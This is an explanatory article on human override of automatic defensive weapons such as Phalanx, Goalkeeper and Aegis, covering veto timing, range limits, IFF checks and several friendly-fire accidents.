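# Human override of automatic defensive weapons: range limits, targeting lockouts and degraded sensors

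## How automatic defensive weapons work and how people can intervene

Some defensive weapons have an automatic mode in which they can detect an incoming missile, aim at it and fire without a person approving each shot. Navies mount them on warships, and armies place them around bases and on armoured vehicles, because a crew may notice a missile only seconds before it arrives. An operator switches on automatic mode and then watches the weapon. If the operator can intervene, it is a supervised autonomous weapon. An override is any operator action that changes what the weapon is doing.

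Air defence became automated gradually. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, describes how the US Navy's Mark 14 gunsight in the Second World War corrected automatically for the distance an aircraft would travel while the shell was in the air, though a gunner still had to hold the aircraft in the sight by hand. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then reduced the time available to respond. In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, and navies that had prepared for crewed aircraft found they had no defence against a small, fast missile flying low over the water. The American response included Phalanx, an automatic gun that entered service aboard the carrier USS *Coral Sea* in 1980. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes this type of weapon as the last line of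 defence, built to respond faster than a human can react.

Such weapons are now common. Bode and Watts cite a count of 89 states with air defence systems from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They also cite an estimate of some 2,000 short-range shipboard systems in more than 45 countries.

### One engagement from start to finish

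Phalanx carries a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and a computer on a single mount. Its operator sits at a panel in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew tracks what is around the ship. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives the fullest public account of what happens after the crew loads the gun and sets it to automatic.

The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each bearing every two thirds of a second. It picks up an approaching object at about 10 nautical miles. The software uses repeated echoes to build a track, a running estimate of the object's position and speed.

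The software then classifies each object by its movement. It discards anything moving away from the ship. It also checks whether the object could still manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. Phalanx does not use IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers a radio signal with a code. A friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at a speed within those bounds can therefore pass the same tests as a missile, and only the operator or a limit set beforehand can then stop the gun from firing at it. Goalkeeper, the Dutch counterpart of Phalanx, however, has an IFF function.

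If several objects pass the tests, the software ranks them. Phalanx can process up to six threats at a time. According to NavWeaps, Goalkeeper can track up to 30 objects and engages the four most urgent, though other published accounts put the number of tracks at 18. Phalanx's tracking radar locks on to the top-ranked threat when it is about 5 miles from the ship. This radar is more precise than the search radar but covers a much narrower patch of sky.

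In manual mode, the panel shows a recommendation to fire and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire by itself. The tracking radar then follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer shifts the aim until the two meet, a method called closed-loop spotting. According to NavWeaps, the gun opens fire at about 2 miles, while other accounts say roughly 1 nautical mile. The shorter distance looks more plausible because NavWeaps itself gives a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres for one of the standard rounds. None of these distances is official.

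The last step is the damage check, in which the software counts a target as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar or if its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then moves to the next threat on the list or ceases fire, while the search radar keeps running throughout. Thales describes the same complete sequence for its Goalkeeper gun, from surveillance to destruction and selection of the next target. That description is hard to reconcile with the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file (2021), which calls Phalanx the only deployed close-in weapon able to do all of this on its own.

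Larger systems divide the same steps among several machines and more people. A search radar may stand some distance from the launcher, a command module compares tracks and plots interception points, and other radars in the network may supply data. According to Bode and Watts, operators are involved at two points: when they assess the threat, consulting their rules of engagement, and when they release the weapon. Between those points, the command module ranks the targets. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text for fire-control technicians, describes a similar choice of mode in the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates a whole ship's sensors and weapons. The system either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires weapons, jams the attacker's radar and launches decoys itself.

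### The main families

Close-in guns such as Phalanx, Goalkeeper and the Russian AK-630 protect the ship that carries them, at ranges of up to a few kilometres. Area missile systems, such as the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, guide missiles against aircraft and other missiles at much longer range, so they can defend a region or a group of ships. Vehicle protection systems, such as the Israeli Trophy, destroy rockets and missiles just before they strike a tank.

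The newest family, counter-drone guns and interceptors, draws heavily on the others. The current version of Phalanx has an infrared camera that helps it engage drones, helicopters and small boats, and its land version has defended bases against rockets and mortar shells since 2005. Kunstmann reports that the US Navy has also used the Phalanx mount for laser weapons. Small drones have been difficult targets, and Bode and Watts cite press reports that the Russian-made Pantsir-S1 struggled against them in Libya. As of 2026, the family also includes small interceptor drones, which Ukraine flies in large numbers against Russian attack drones.

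### Approval, supervision and the trouble with "the loop"

These weapons have three main levels of human control. Some need a person's approval for each target. Supervised autonomous weapons select targets and fire by themselves while an operator watches and can intervene. Unsupervised ones do so with nobody in a position to intervene. The level depends as much on the weapon's setting as on the weapon itself, since one switch changes Phalanx from needing approval to firing by itself under supervision.

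Officials and campaigners usually describe these degrees as a person "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, matches these phrases to the categories of US policy. But the phrases leave out differences that determine whether an operator can prevent a mistake. Bode and Watts, drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, use a finer scale of five levels. The middle column below adds what happens if the operator does not respond.

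| Who selects the target | If the operator does nothing | Label in Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, after deliberating about that target | No shot | In the loop |
| The operator, from a list that software suggests | No shot | In the loop |
| Software, and the operator must approve | No shot | On the loop |
| Software, and the operator has limited time to veto | The weapon fires | On the loop |
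| Software alone | The weapon fires | Out of the loop |

"On the loop" thus covers two arrangements with opposite defaults. When the operator is distracted or confused, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while one that the operator can only veto goes ahead. Even within one report, Bode and Watts call a weapon that needs approval "on the loop" in their scale but "in the loop" where they describe the stages of an engagement. They also argue that the distinction between approval and veto can disappear in practice, because an operator who must approve targets at machine speed has little more than a brief chance to object.

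A person "in the loop" may still lose control of a weapon after launch. The Congressional Research Service puts "fire and forget" missiles in this category because a person picks the target beforehand, but that person may have no way to call the missile back. An operator watching Phalanx in automatic mode is only "on the loop" but can still interrupt the gun mid-burst.

Official statements are also loosely worded. In 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that even with Phalanx a person must authorise the release of weapons. British military doctrine from 2017 describes the gun destroying incoming rockets in automatic mode. Both statements can be true if "authorise" means switching the gun on for a period, but a listener could easily take it to mean approving every shot. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counts a weapon as autonomous if, for some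 time after a person deploys it, sensor readings can trigger force without direct human approval. By that test Phalanx and Goalkeeper are autonomous weapons, supervised or not, though PAX adds that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer types.

### Four kinds of override

An operator can intervene in four ways. A veto cancels an attack before the weapon fires. A stop ends firing that has already begun. An in-flight abort destroys, disables or diverts a missile or interceptor on its way to the target. Retargeting switches the weapon from one target to another.

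All four depend on the same conditions. The operator needs a good enough picture of the scene to see that something is wrong, and enough time to judge it and act. The command path, meaning the switches, cables, software or radio link that carry the order, must work. The weapon's design must also let the order take effect at that point in the engagement. If one condition fails, the others cannot make up for it.

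Bode and Watts point out that ordinary descriptions of the operator's role assume that the operator knows what is happening around the weapon and how its software selects and ranks threats. An operator who does not understand the software may see a target on the display without knowing why the computer chose it. Better sensors help operators understand the surroundings, but a camera image does less to explain the ranking. The control stations of the current Phalanx let operators visually track and identify a target before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by RTX, the company that makes the gun.

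A veto is the least demanding intervention because the operator only has to doubt that the weapon should fire at an object, not know what the object is. In the manual mode of Phalanx, withholding the fire command is enough. In automatic mode, the operator has to use a manual override to make the gun disengage the target before the gun reaches its firing point.

Stopping the gun requires the same information but happens later, and it cannot undo what has already happened. At its higher rate, Phalanx fires 75 rounds for every second the operator hesitates, and it would empty a full 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. The gun also ends its own bursts. The Federation of American Scientists' *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists "cease fire" among the automatic functions. A manual stop therefore matters most when the software has the wrong target or has failed to detect that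 the right one is already destroyed.

Operators cannot abort a bullet in flight because it cannot receive orders. The land version of Phalanx fires rounds that self-destruct when their tracer burns out, which protects people below, but this happens automatically and operators cannot trigger it early. Operators can abort a missile or an interceptor drone in flight only if it has a link to receive the order and a way to act on it, such as a self-destruct charge or the ability to steer away on command.

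Retargeting is the most demanding intervention because it means cancelling one attack and starting another. The operator must not only recognise that the current target is wrong, which is enough for a veto or stop, but also identify a correct one. The system must have a usable track on the new target, which must be within the weapon's range and permitted field of fire. The tracking radar must then lock on again and the computer must calculate a new aim before the new threat arrives. Turning the gun is easier, as the Phalanx mount moves at 115 degrees a second. Retargeting a missile already in flight also requires a link to the missile and enough remaining speed and fuel for it to change course.

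Weapons that choose their own next target pose a further difficulty. Shephard Media's *Thales wins Netherlands Goalkeeper modification contract* describes how Goalkeeper searches continuously so that it can switch quickly to the next priority target. An operator who prefers a different target has to override that ranking during the engagement. Mistaken retargeting can leave the ship open to a missile, as a mistaken veto can, but it can also direct fire at something the weapon would not otherwise have engaged.

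### Meaningful human control

Much of the international debate about such weapons concerns the demand for meaningful human control, a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. At its simplest, it means that people should keep enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be answerable for each attack. Its proponents agree that a machine should not apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. What else the phrase requires is disputed. Bode and Watts distinguish three elements in the proposals: the weapon's design, including limits on the types of target; the conditions of use, such as where and for how long it may operate; and the relation between operator and machine, including the operator's understanding of the weapon and ability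 to switch it off. Override belongs to the third element, and governments and campaigners disagree about how far careful design and restricted conditions of use can replace it.

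## How much time an operator has

The veto window is the time between the moment an operator can first judge a target and the last moment at which a veto still takes effect. A simple formula gives its length:

veto window = (distance at first usable detection − distance at last useful firing point) ÷ closing speed − processing time

A detection is usable once the track is steady enough for a person to judge, which happens some time after the first faint echo. The last useful firing point is the shortest distance at which the weapon can fire and still stop the target. Processing time is the seconds the system needs to build the track before the operator sees it and to aim after the operator decides.

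The formula gives the longest possible window. If a weapon needs approval to fire, the operator can decide as late as the last useful firing point. In automatic mode, the weapon fires as soon as its conditions are met, so the operator has to veto before then. The two moments are close together for Phalanx because the gun has a short range. A missile system that can fire at long range may meet its conditions well before the last useful firing point, and the operator then loses much of the window unless the designers build in a delay.

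### A sea-skimming missile

Many anti-ship missiles fly within a few metres of the water, so the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar for most of their flight. The distance at which they come into view, in kilometres, is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the missile's height, both in metres. (Geometry alone would give 3.57 instead of 4.12, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards and so extends their reach.)

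For an antenna 15 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the radar horizon is about 25 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 84 seconds. A supersonic missile at 900 metres a second covers it in 28 seconds. Doubling the antenna's height extends the horizon by less than 7 kilometres, and a missile that descends to 2 metres shortens it by more than 3 kilometres.

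These are times to impact, so the operator has less time than this to act. The table assumes that the last useful firing point for a gun is 1.5 kilometres and uses the approximate Phalanx detection distances given earlier. It does not yet subtract processing time.

| Where the operator can first judge the missile | Window at 300 m/s | Window at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| At the radar horizon, 25 km | 79 seconds | 26 seconds |
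| When the Phalanx search radar picks it up, 18.5 km | 57 seconds | 19 seconds |
| When the Phalanx tracking radar locks on, 8 km | 22 seconds | 7 seconds |

The top row is a best case, because waves clutter the radar picture, a small missile returns a weak echo, and jamming can shorten the detection range further.

Processing time depends partly on how fast the radar turns. The SMART-S Mk2, a Dutch naval surveillance radar, turns 13.5 times a minute in its normal mode and 27 times in its defence mode. If the software needs three echoes to form a track, almost 9 seconds pass between the first echo and the third in normal mode. A supersonic missile travels 8 kilometres in that time. The Phalanx search radar turns 90 times a minute, so its first and third echoes are 1.3 seconds apart.

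Goalkeeper reportedly took 5.5 seconds in a sea trial to detect and destroy a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The gun opened fire when the missile was 1,500 metres away and finished by 300 metres, a distance the missile would cover in about 1.8 seconds. An operator would therefore have had about 3.7 seconds between detection and the first shot to veto firing.

Defensive missiles reach further than guns, but they must be launched early because the target keeps approaching while they fly. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the Sea Sparrow, a ship-launched defensive missile, a best intercept range of 1.5 to 6.5 kilometres and a flight time of 6 to 25 seconds. To intercept a 300-metre-a-second missile 6.5 kilometres out, the ship must launch when the target is still 14 kilometres away. Against a 900-metre-a-second missile, it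 would have to launch at 29 kilometres, before the target had crossed the horizon at 25 kilometres. The intercept must therefore happen closer to the ship, and every second an operator spends deciding brings it closer still. The same study describes the fire-control system as automatic, with a person present only to intervene.

An operator has almost no time once a missile is within gun range. A missile 1.5 kilometres away arrives in 5 seconds at 300 metres a second and in 1.7 seconds at 900. In January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a Houthi missile about 1.6 kilometres from the ship, according to US officials cited in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). Tollast puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, which would have left about 5 seconds before impact.

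### Noticing, identifying and deciding

In laboratory tests, people press a button about a quarter of a second after an expected light comes on, and they take longer when different lights call for different buttons. These times don't show that as little as 1.7 seconds is enough for an operator, because they measure only how fast a person responds to a known signal. An operator also has to notice the track among others, work out what it is and decide whether the weapon should fire.

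The United States drew this distinction at UN talks on autonomous weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote its delegation as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgment. Besides speed, Bode and Watts name task complexity and the demands on operators as obstacles to such judgment. Kunstmann's comparison of close-in weapons with human reaction times therefore understates the gap.

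The experience of the destroyer USS *Carney*, which spent almost eight months under threat from Houthi missiles and drones, is a better guide to the time a crew needs. Its commander said the crew took between nine and 20 seconds to establish whether a missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and then make sure that nobody was out on deck (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*).

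Those times fit comfortably within the table's window for a subsonic missile seen at the horizon. For a supersonic missile, a 20-second decision uses up most of the 26 seconds available at the horizon and is too long if the operator first sees the track at 18.5 kilometres. Even the nine-second decision is too long if it starts only once the Phalanx tracking radar has locked on to such a missile.

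The commander's figure is recalled rather than measured, and it describes a crew deciding whether to defend the ship against ballistic missiles. A single operator deciding whether to veto an automatic gun could be quicker, because doubt is enough to justify a veto, or slower, if settling the doubt means calling an unidentified aircraft by radio. The *Carney*'s crew was trained, expected attacks and had practised on real ones. An operator who has watched an empty screen for hours would probably need longer.

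Laboratory reaction times apply to operators only as a minimum. A person needs at least about a quarter of a second to intervene, but laboratory results cannot establish that someone given two or three seconds will intervene wisely. Training and agreed procedures can shorten the time an operator actually needs, while fatigue, ambiguous tracks and the need to ask a superior lengthen it.

### Vehicle protection systems

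For systems that protect armoured vehicles, even the laboratory minimum is often too long. *Hardkill APS overview* (2017), from the independent armoured-vehicle blog Below the Turret Ring, uses two measures. The system reaction time is how long the system takes to detect, engage and defeat a threat. The minimum defeat distance is the shortest range at which an enemy can fire and the system still has time to defeat the threat.

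Dean (2024), in *Active protection systems*, reports a reaction time of less than 0.1 seconds for Diamant, a French system then in testing. For the German StrikeShield he reports 560 microseconds between detection and engagement, a figure from its maker, Rheinmetall. A rocket flying at an assumed 300 metres a second covers 30 metres in a tenth of a second and 17 centimetres in 560 microseconds. At that speed, a rocket fired from 50 metres away arrives in 0.17 seconds, before even a person waiting for the signal could press a button.

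Shots from farther away leave more time. The Israeli Iron Fist can detect threats at 1.5 kilometres, according to Dean, and a missile fired from that distance at the same speed would take 5 seconds to arrive. But a crew cannot rely on the enemy to fire from far away, and a system that waited for approval would fail in the ambushes armies buy it to protect against.

The crew's real choice is therefore whether to switch the system on, which it must decide before it knows what the system will fire at. Software makes the later decisions. Trophy, for instance, does not fire if it calculates that a projectile will miss the vehicle. Such software protects the vehicle and saves ammunition, but the danger to nearby soldiers or civilians depends on where they are when the system fires, which may be an hour after the crew switched it on.

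Finer control over the system would help. Senior non-commissioned officers who took part in trials of Iron Fist on the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle suggested changes, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. One would let the commander put selected protection zones on standby while soldiers climb in and out. The commander still could not veto a particular shot, but could match the setting to what is happening around the vehicle.

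### Many targets at once

A window long enough for one target may be too short for several. Suppose 20 drones arrive over 40 seconds and one operator needs 5 seconds to review each. The operator reviews eight and leaves 12 unreviewed. If each review took nine seconds, as the *Carney*'s fastest decisions did, the operator would complete only four.

In automatic mode the weapon engages the other 12 without anyone having looked at them, while a weapon that needs approval lets them through. Three operators could keep up if the system divided the list among them. A single operator could check only the doubtful tracks, but would then depend on the software to identify them.

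Faster missiles leave an operator less time. According to NavWeaps' *30mm Goalkeeper*, the gun can probably deal with two pairs of sea-skimming missiles as little as five seconds apart. An operator who needed five seconds to review each missile would have reviewed only one when the second pair arrived.

Reported attacks are much larger than the 20-drone example, but national totals are a poor measure of the load on one crew. The largest Russian attack on Ukraine so far, on 13 and 14 May 2026, involved 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Even if all the drones had come within one 14-hour night, they would have averaged one every 32 seconds across the whole country. Crews become overloaded when many drones reach the same place together. Russian officials said about 600 Ukrainian drones headed for the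 Moscow region on one night in November 2026, a claim The Kyiv Independent could not verify. An attacker with that many drones could easily send 20 at one site within a minute.

Warships have faced smaller numbers. The destroyer USS *Spruance* shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its whole 2026 deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). On 26 December 2023, the destroyer USS *Laboon* and carrier aircraft shot down 17 drones and missiles over 10 hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. If weapons arrived evenly spaced at such rates, an operator would have ample time to approve each engagement, but an attacker has good reason to make them arrive close together.

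### When the operator has minutes

Some threats are slow enough that their speed does not justify automatic mode. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at roughly 50 metres a second. If a ship's radar can pick it out at the 25-kilometre horizon, the operator has almost eight minutes before it comes within 1.5 kilometres. Reviewing the 20 drones in the saturation example takes 100 seconds, so an operator who sees the whole group at that distance can review them all with about six minutes to spare. In that example, 12 drones go unreviewed because the reviews start only as the drones arrive. Better radar, or a link to a radar further forward, can therefore give operators time to make decisions that seemed to require automation.

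But attack drones are becoming faster. A jet-powered drone flying at an assumed 150 metres a second would cut the eight minutes to about two and a half. The Ukrainian Air Force now counts jet-powered drones separately. Its figures for three nights in November 2026 appear in Interfax-Ukraine's *Air defense downs 126 of 141 Russian drones* and in two UA.NEWS reports, *Russia attacked Ukraine with 96 drones, including 64 jet-powered ones* (2026) and *air defense forces shot down and neutralized 101 of 140 Russian drones* (2026).

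| Night ending | Jet-powered share of the attack | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November | 73 of 141 | 59 of 73 (81%) | 67 of 68 (99%) |
| 24 November | 64 of 96 | 45 of 64 (70%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| 29 November | 93 of 140 | 55 of 93 (59%) | 46 of 47 (98%) |

The defenders stopped a smaller share of the jet-powered drones on all three nights. Shorter warning may be one reason, though some interceptors may be too slow to catch them. The figures are preliminary, and the "other" column includes decoys.

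Slow drones leave an operator minutes to decide, but that time is harder to use in a mixed attack. *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three US destroyers during one passage through the strait. A crew in that position has to prepare for the fastest weapon that might appear, even if everything on the screen is slow. If it switches to automatic mode for that reason, it also stops approving shots at the slow drones, unless the system allows a different mode for each type of target.

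## Range limits and engagement zones

In automatic mode, a weapon's targets depend mainly on limits that people set beforehand. These limits define the engagement zone, the volume of space in which the weapon may fire, sometimes with a time limit. Some are firing inhibits, built-in bars on firing in certain directions, at certain ranges or at certain kinds of object. The weapon checks the limits itself, so they take up none of the operator's few seconds. Many people find air defence systems unproblematic because they assume that strict limits amount to human control. Bode and Watts reject this view.

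A limit fails if the measurement it depends on is wrong or missing. The information required ranges from almost none to data from several sensors and the cooperation of a pilot.

### Barred directions

The most dependable limits are stops on the gun mount. Phalanx can turn 150 degrees to either side of its centreline, leaving a 60-degree arc behind it that the barrel cannot reach. Masts and decks may still be within reach, so naval guns commonly have a cut-out that breaks the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at the ship's own structure. Both devices depend only on the angle of the mount, so jamming, fog or a broken radar does not affect them.

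Permanently barred firing sectors protect only what is fixed to the ship. To bar fire towards a neighbouring ship, the software needs that ship's current position. A ship crossing at 15 knots, 5 kilometres away, shifts in bearing by about 5 degrees a minute, so a narrow barred sector that an operator entered two minutes ago may no longer cover it. Bearings measured from the bow also change when the firing ship turns, so the software needs a correct compass heading to keep the sector in place.

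### Range, speed and course

A radar measures range by timing an echo, and a timing error of one millionth of a second shifts the result by 150 metres, a tenth of the effective range of Phalanx. The maximum range prevents the weapon from wasting ammunition on objects it cannot hit. The minimum range is there partly because misseles need some distance to arm and steer, and partly because wreckage from a close target can hit the ship. In 1983 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Antrim* hit a target drone at close range during an exercise, and the debris bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor. A longer minimum range can prevent such accidents in exercises, but holding fire on a real missile because it has come too close would usually make matters worse.

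The range at which a gun may open fire is much shorter than the distance its bullets travel. Phalanx rounds are effective to about 1,490 metres but can fly about 5,500. A circle with the larger radius covers nearly 14 times the area of the smaller one, and a bullet that misses can hit someone anywhere along its path. The land version of Phalanx fires self-destructing ammunition, which shortens that path.

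Speed tests usually apply to closing speed, the rate at which the range shrinks. This depends on direction as well as speed. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, at an angle of 60 degrees to the line between it and the ship, closes at 150 metres a second. A minimum closing speed of 200 metres a second would exclude it, which is sensible if the missile is going to pass by but dangerous if it is about to turn towards the ship.

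The course test asks how close the object will come if it flies straight on:

predicted miss distance = range × sin(angle between the object's course and the line to the ship)

At 5 kilometres, an error of 2 degrees in an object's measured course changes the predicted distance at which it will pass the ship by about 175 metres, more than the length of a destroyer. At 1 kilometre, the same error changes it by 35 metres. The prediction therefore becomes reliable only as the object gets near, when little time remains to correct a mistake.

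### Boundaries, corridors and time limits

A zone that moves with the ship needs only ranges and bearings measured from the ship. A boundary fixed on a map, such as a coastline the weapon must not fire across, also requires the weapon's own position, so a navigation error shifts the whole boundary.

A protected corridor is a strip of airspace, usually with set heights and hours, into which the weapon is not allowed to fire, so that friendly aircraft can fly home through it. It depends on the measured position and height of each aircraft, and on pilots who know where the corridor is and can keep to it. An attacker who discovers the corridor can also use it.

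Enforcing a time limit takes only a clock, but whoever sets the limit has to predict how long the surroundings will stay the same. A fishing boat or an airliner can arrive well before the period ends. US policy requires autonomous weapons to operate within limits of time and area, but these limits don't provide a way to distinguish a missile from an aircraft.

### IFF checks

An IFF check needs a working transponder in the aircraft, working equipment on the ship or at the battery, and matching codes. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either.

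The equipment that sends the IFF query can also fail. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F-18 that was returning to its carrier, and both crew members ejected. The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators had just come on shift and did not know that the cruiser's IFF system had malfunctioned, so the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Even without IFF, other data should have shown the operators that the jets were friendly, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command also blames a lack of cohesion across the carrier's group of ships.

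In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the battery's software mistook the aircraft for a missile. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* notes that identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented this. It quotes a Pentagon task force which found that IFF "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already exposed the problem.

### How the rules combine

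Designers usually join such limits with "and", so the weapon fires only if every condition is true. Suppose a frigate near an aircraft carrier has an automatic gun that follows the seven invented rules below. A friendly jet is flying back to the carrier at 175 metres a second. Its transponder has failed, and it has dropped below the corridor, which runs from 300 to 600 metres above the sea.

| The gun may fire only if | What the rule depends on | Reading for the jet | Condition met? |
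|---|---|---|---|
| The time is before 18:00 | A clock | 17:42 | Yes |
| The range is 300 to 1,500 metres | Radar range | 1,400 metres | Yes |
| The closing speed is 100 to 1,000 metres a second | Change in radar range | 173 metres a second | Yes |
| The object will pass within 200 metres, measured on the map | Range and bearing from several echoes | 100 metres | Yes |
| The barrel points outside all barred directions | Mount angle and ship's heading | Clear | Yes |
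| The object is outside the corridor | The object's position and height | 210 metres up, below the corridor | Yes |
| No friendly IFF reply arrives | IFF equipment on both sides | Silence | Yes |

The gun fires at the jet even though every sensor on the frigate has worked correctly. If the jet had been flying 90 metres higher, or if its transponder had worked, one failed check would have blocked the shot. The clock and the range limit could not have helped, because neither can distinguish a jet from a missile in the same place.

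The order of the rules in this list does not affect the result, but order does matter when a crew writes separate rules with different outcomes, as crews do on Aegis ships.

### The rules of Aegis

The tests in Phalanx are part of its design, and the operator can adjust only some of the values. Aegis gives its crew far more freedom. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, describes a method called control by doctrine. The crew enters "doctrine statements", each in the form of an if-then rule, into the part of the system that assesses tracks. The statements can test:

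- position, including range, bearing and altitude
- movement, including course, speed, whether the object is inbound and how close it will pass
- identity and IFF reply
- whether the object is in the air, on the surface or under water

An invented statement might read, "If an air track is inbound, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and without a friendly IFF reply, then engage it." The values in real statements are not public, and an attacker who knew them could plan a flight path to avoid them.

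Before a deployment, the crew finds out which threats are likely in the region and writes general statements and statements for particular threats. The crew should revise them when the ship moves to another region, because statements written for the previous region may not suit the new threats.

The statements can also affect one another. If one statement orders an attack on fast, low, inbound objects and another forbids fire in a corridor, whether the system fires on a jet flying low in the corridor depends on which statement takes priority. A crew that writes ten statements has 45 pairs to check for such conflicts. Combat systems operators whom Montgomery interviewed distrusted the automatic setting, partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. They also knew that coastal clutter and unsettled air can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones.

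The US Navy therefore adds a deliberate break before firing. It writes the need for human approval into the statements and also uses a Fire Inhibit Switch, which a crew member turns with a key to disable the ship's vertical missile launchers. Because the switch doesn't depend on any measurement, it still prevents a launch when an airliner has been misidentified as a missile, but it also prevents a launch against a real missile.

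Montgomery argues that this caution could be fatal and imagines the destroyer USS *Nitze* in the South China Sea with the switch off. Supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm, and the ship's own missiles launch too late. This fictional scenario assumes far less warning than the roughly 28 seconds a crew has if its radar detects a supersonic missile at the horizon, but it shows how much the case for approval depends on early detection. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the Navy has struck the right balance, because the radar's error rate is classified.

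### Three Phalanx accidents

In October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off Virginia. The gun hit the drone but engaged it again as it fell. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS *Iwo Jima*, killing the ship's navigator and injuring another sailor. The Navy's first statement left open whether bullets or fragments had hit the two men.

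The damage check failed here because the software still treated the falling drone as a threat. A barred sector around the *Iwo Jima* would still have stopped the second burst. A minimum barrel elevation might also have worked, since a gun that follows a falling target ends up pointing at the height of other ships. Crews can set one for an exercise, but in combat it would prevent the gun from hitting sea-skimming missiles.

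The second accident happened in combat on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, when Iraqi forces attacked the battleship USS *Missouri* with Silkworm anti-ship missiles. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* records that flares and chaff, a cloud of metal strips that returns false radar echoes, confused a missile's guidance and that the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot it down. The note does not mention what the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* did. According to other accounts, its Phalanx was searching for targets automatically, locked on to the *Missouri*'s chaff and fired. Four rounds hit the battleship, but nobody was hurt.

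The *Missouri* was 2 to 3 nautical miles (about 3.7 to 5.6 kilometres) away. That is more than twice the gun's effective range but mostly within the distance its bullets can travel. The range limit could not protect the battleship because it applied to the chaff the gun was aiming at, not to whatever lay behind the chaff. The gun lacked a barred sector that followed the *Missouri* as both ships moved.

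It is less clear why the chaff passed the speed test, since chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind. A low minimum setting or a false track could explain it. The layout of the defences made such a mix-up more likely. *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS*, a Los Angeles Times guide from the same month, places chaff and electronic countermeasures less than 2 miles from the ship and Phalanx at 1 mile. When ships sail close together, one ship's decoys can therefore drift into the zone covered by another's gun.

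In the third accident, on 4 June 1996, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down a US A-6 Intruder west of Hawaii instead of the target the aircraft was towing. Both aviators ejected and were rescued by the *Yugiri*. *JAPAN ACCIDENTALLY DOWNS U.S. FIGHTER* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that Japanese defence officials said the gun should have been programmed so that it could not hit the plane, and that they suspected a mechanical fault.

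The Virginian-Pilot's *HUMAN ERROR CITED IN DOWNING OF NAVY PLANE BY JAPANESE* (1996) reports that the Japanese inquiry blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake. The limit that failed was thus a procedural one, the rule to hold fire until the aircraft was clear. The exercise also put pressure on that rule, because its purpose was to test how quickly the ship would respond.

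Whether software could have replaced the procedure depends on the length of the tow cable, which is in dispute. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, or 175 metres a second. It cites US officials who said the cable was about 2.5 miles long and a Japanese official who said it was only 100 metres. With the longer cable, the target would have followed the aircraft by 23 seconds. If the aircraft flew straight over the ship, it would have been 2.5 kilometres past the ship and moving away when the target came within 1.5 kilometres. Software could then have used the range limit and the closing-course test to tell the two apart. With the shorter cable, the target would have followed by about half a second, and no plausible range limit would have been safe.

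TWZ describes the cameras later added to Phalanx as a useful visual form of IFF. They work without a transponder, but only if the view is clear and the operator has time to look.

### What tighter limits cost

Each condition joined by "and" can only reduce the number of objects the weapon fires at, whether they are friendly aircraft or missiles. If each of seven conditions wrongly excluded 1 in 100 real missiles, and the errors were independent, the weapon would fail to fire at about 7 in every 100.

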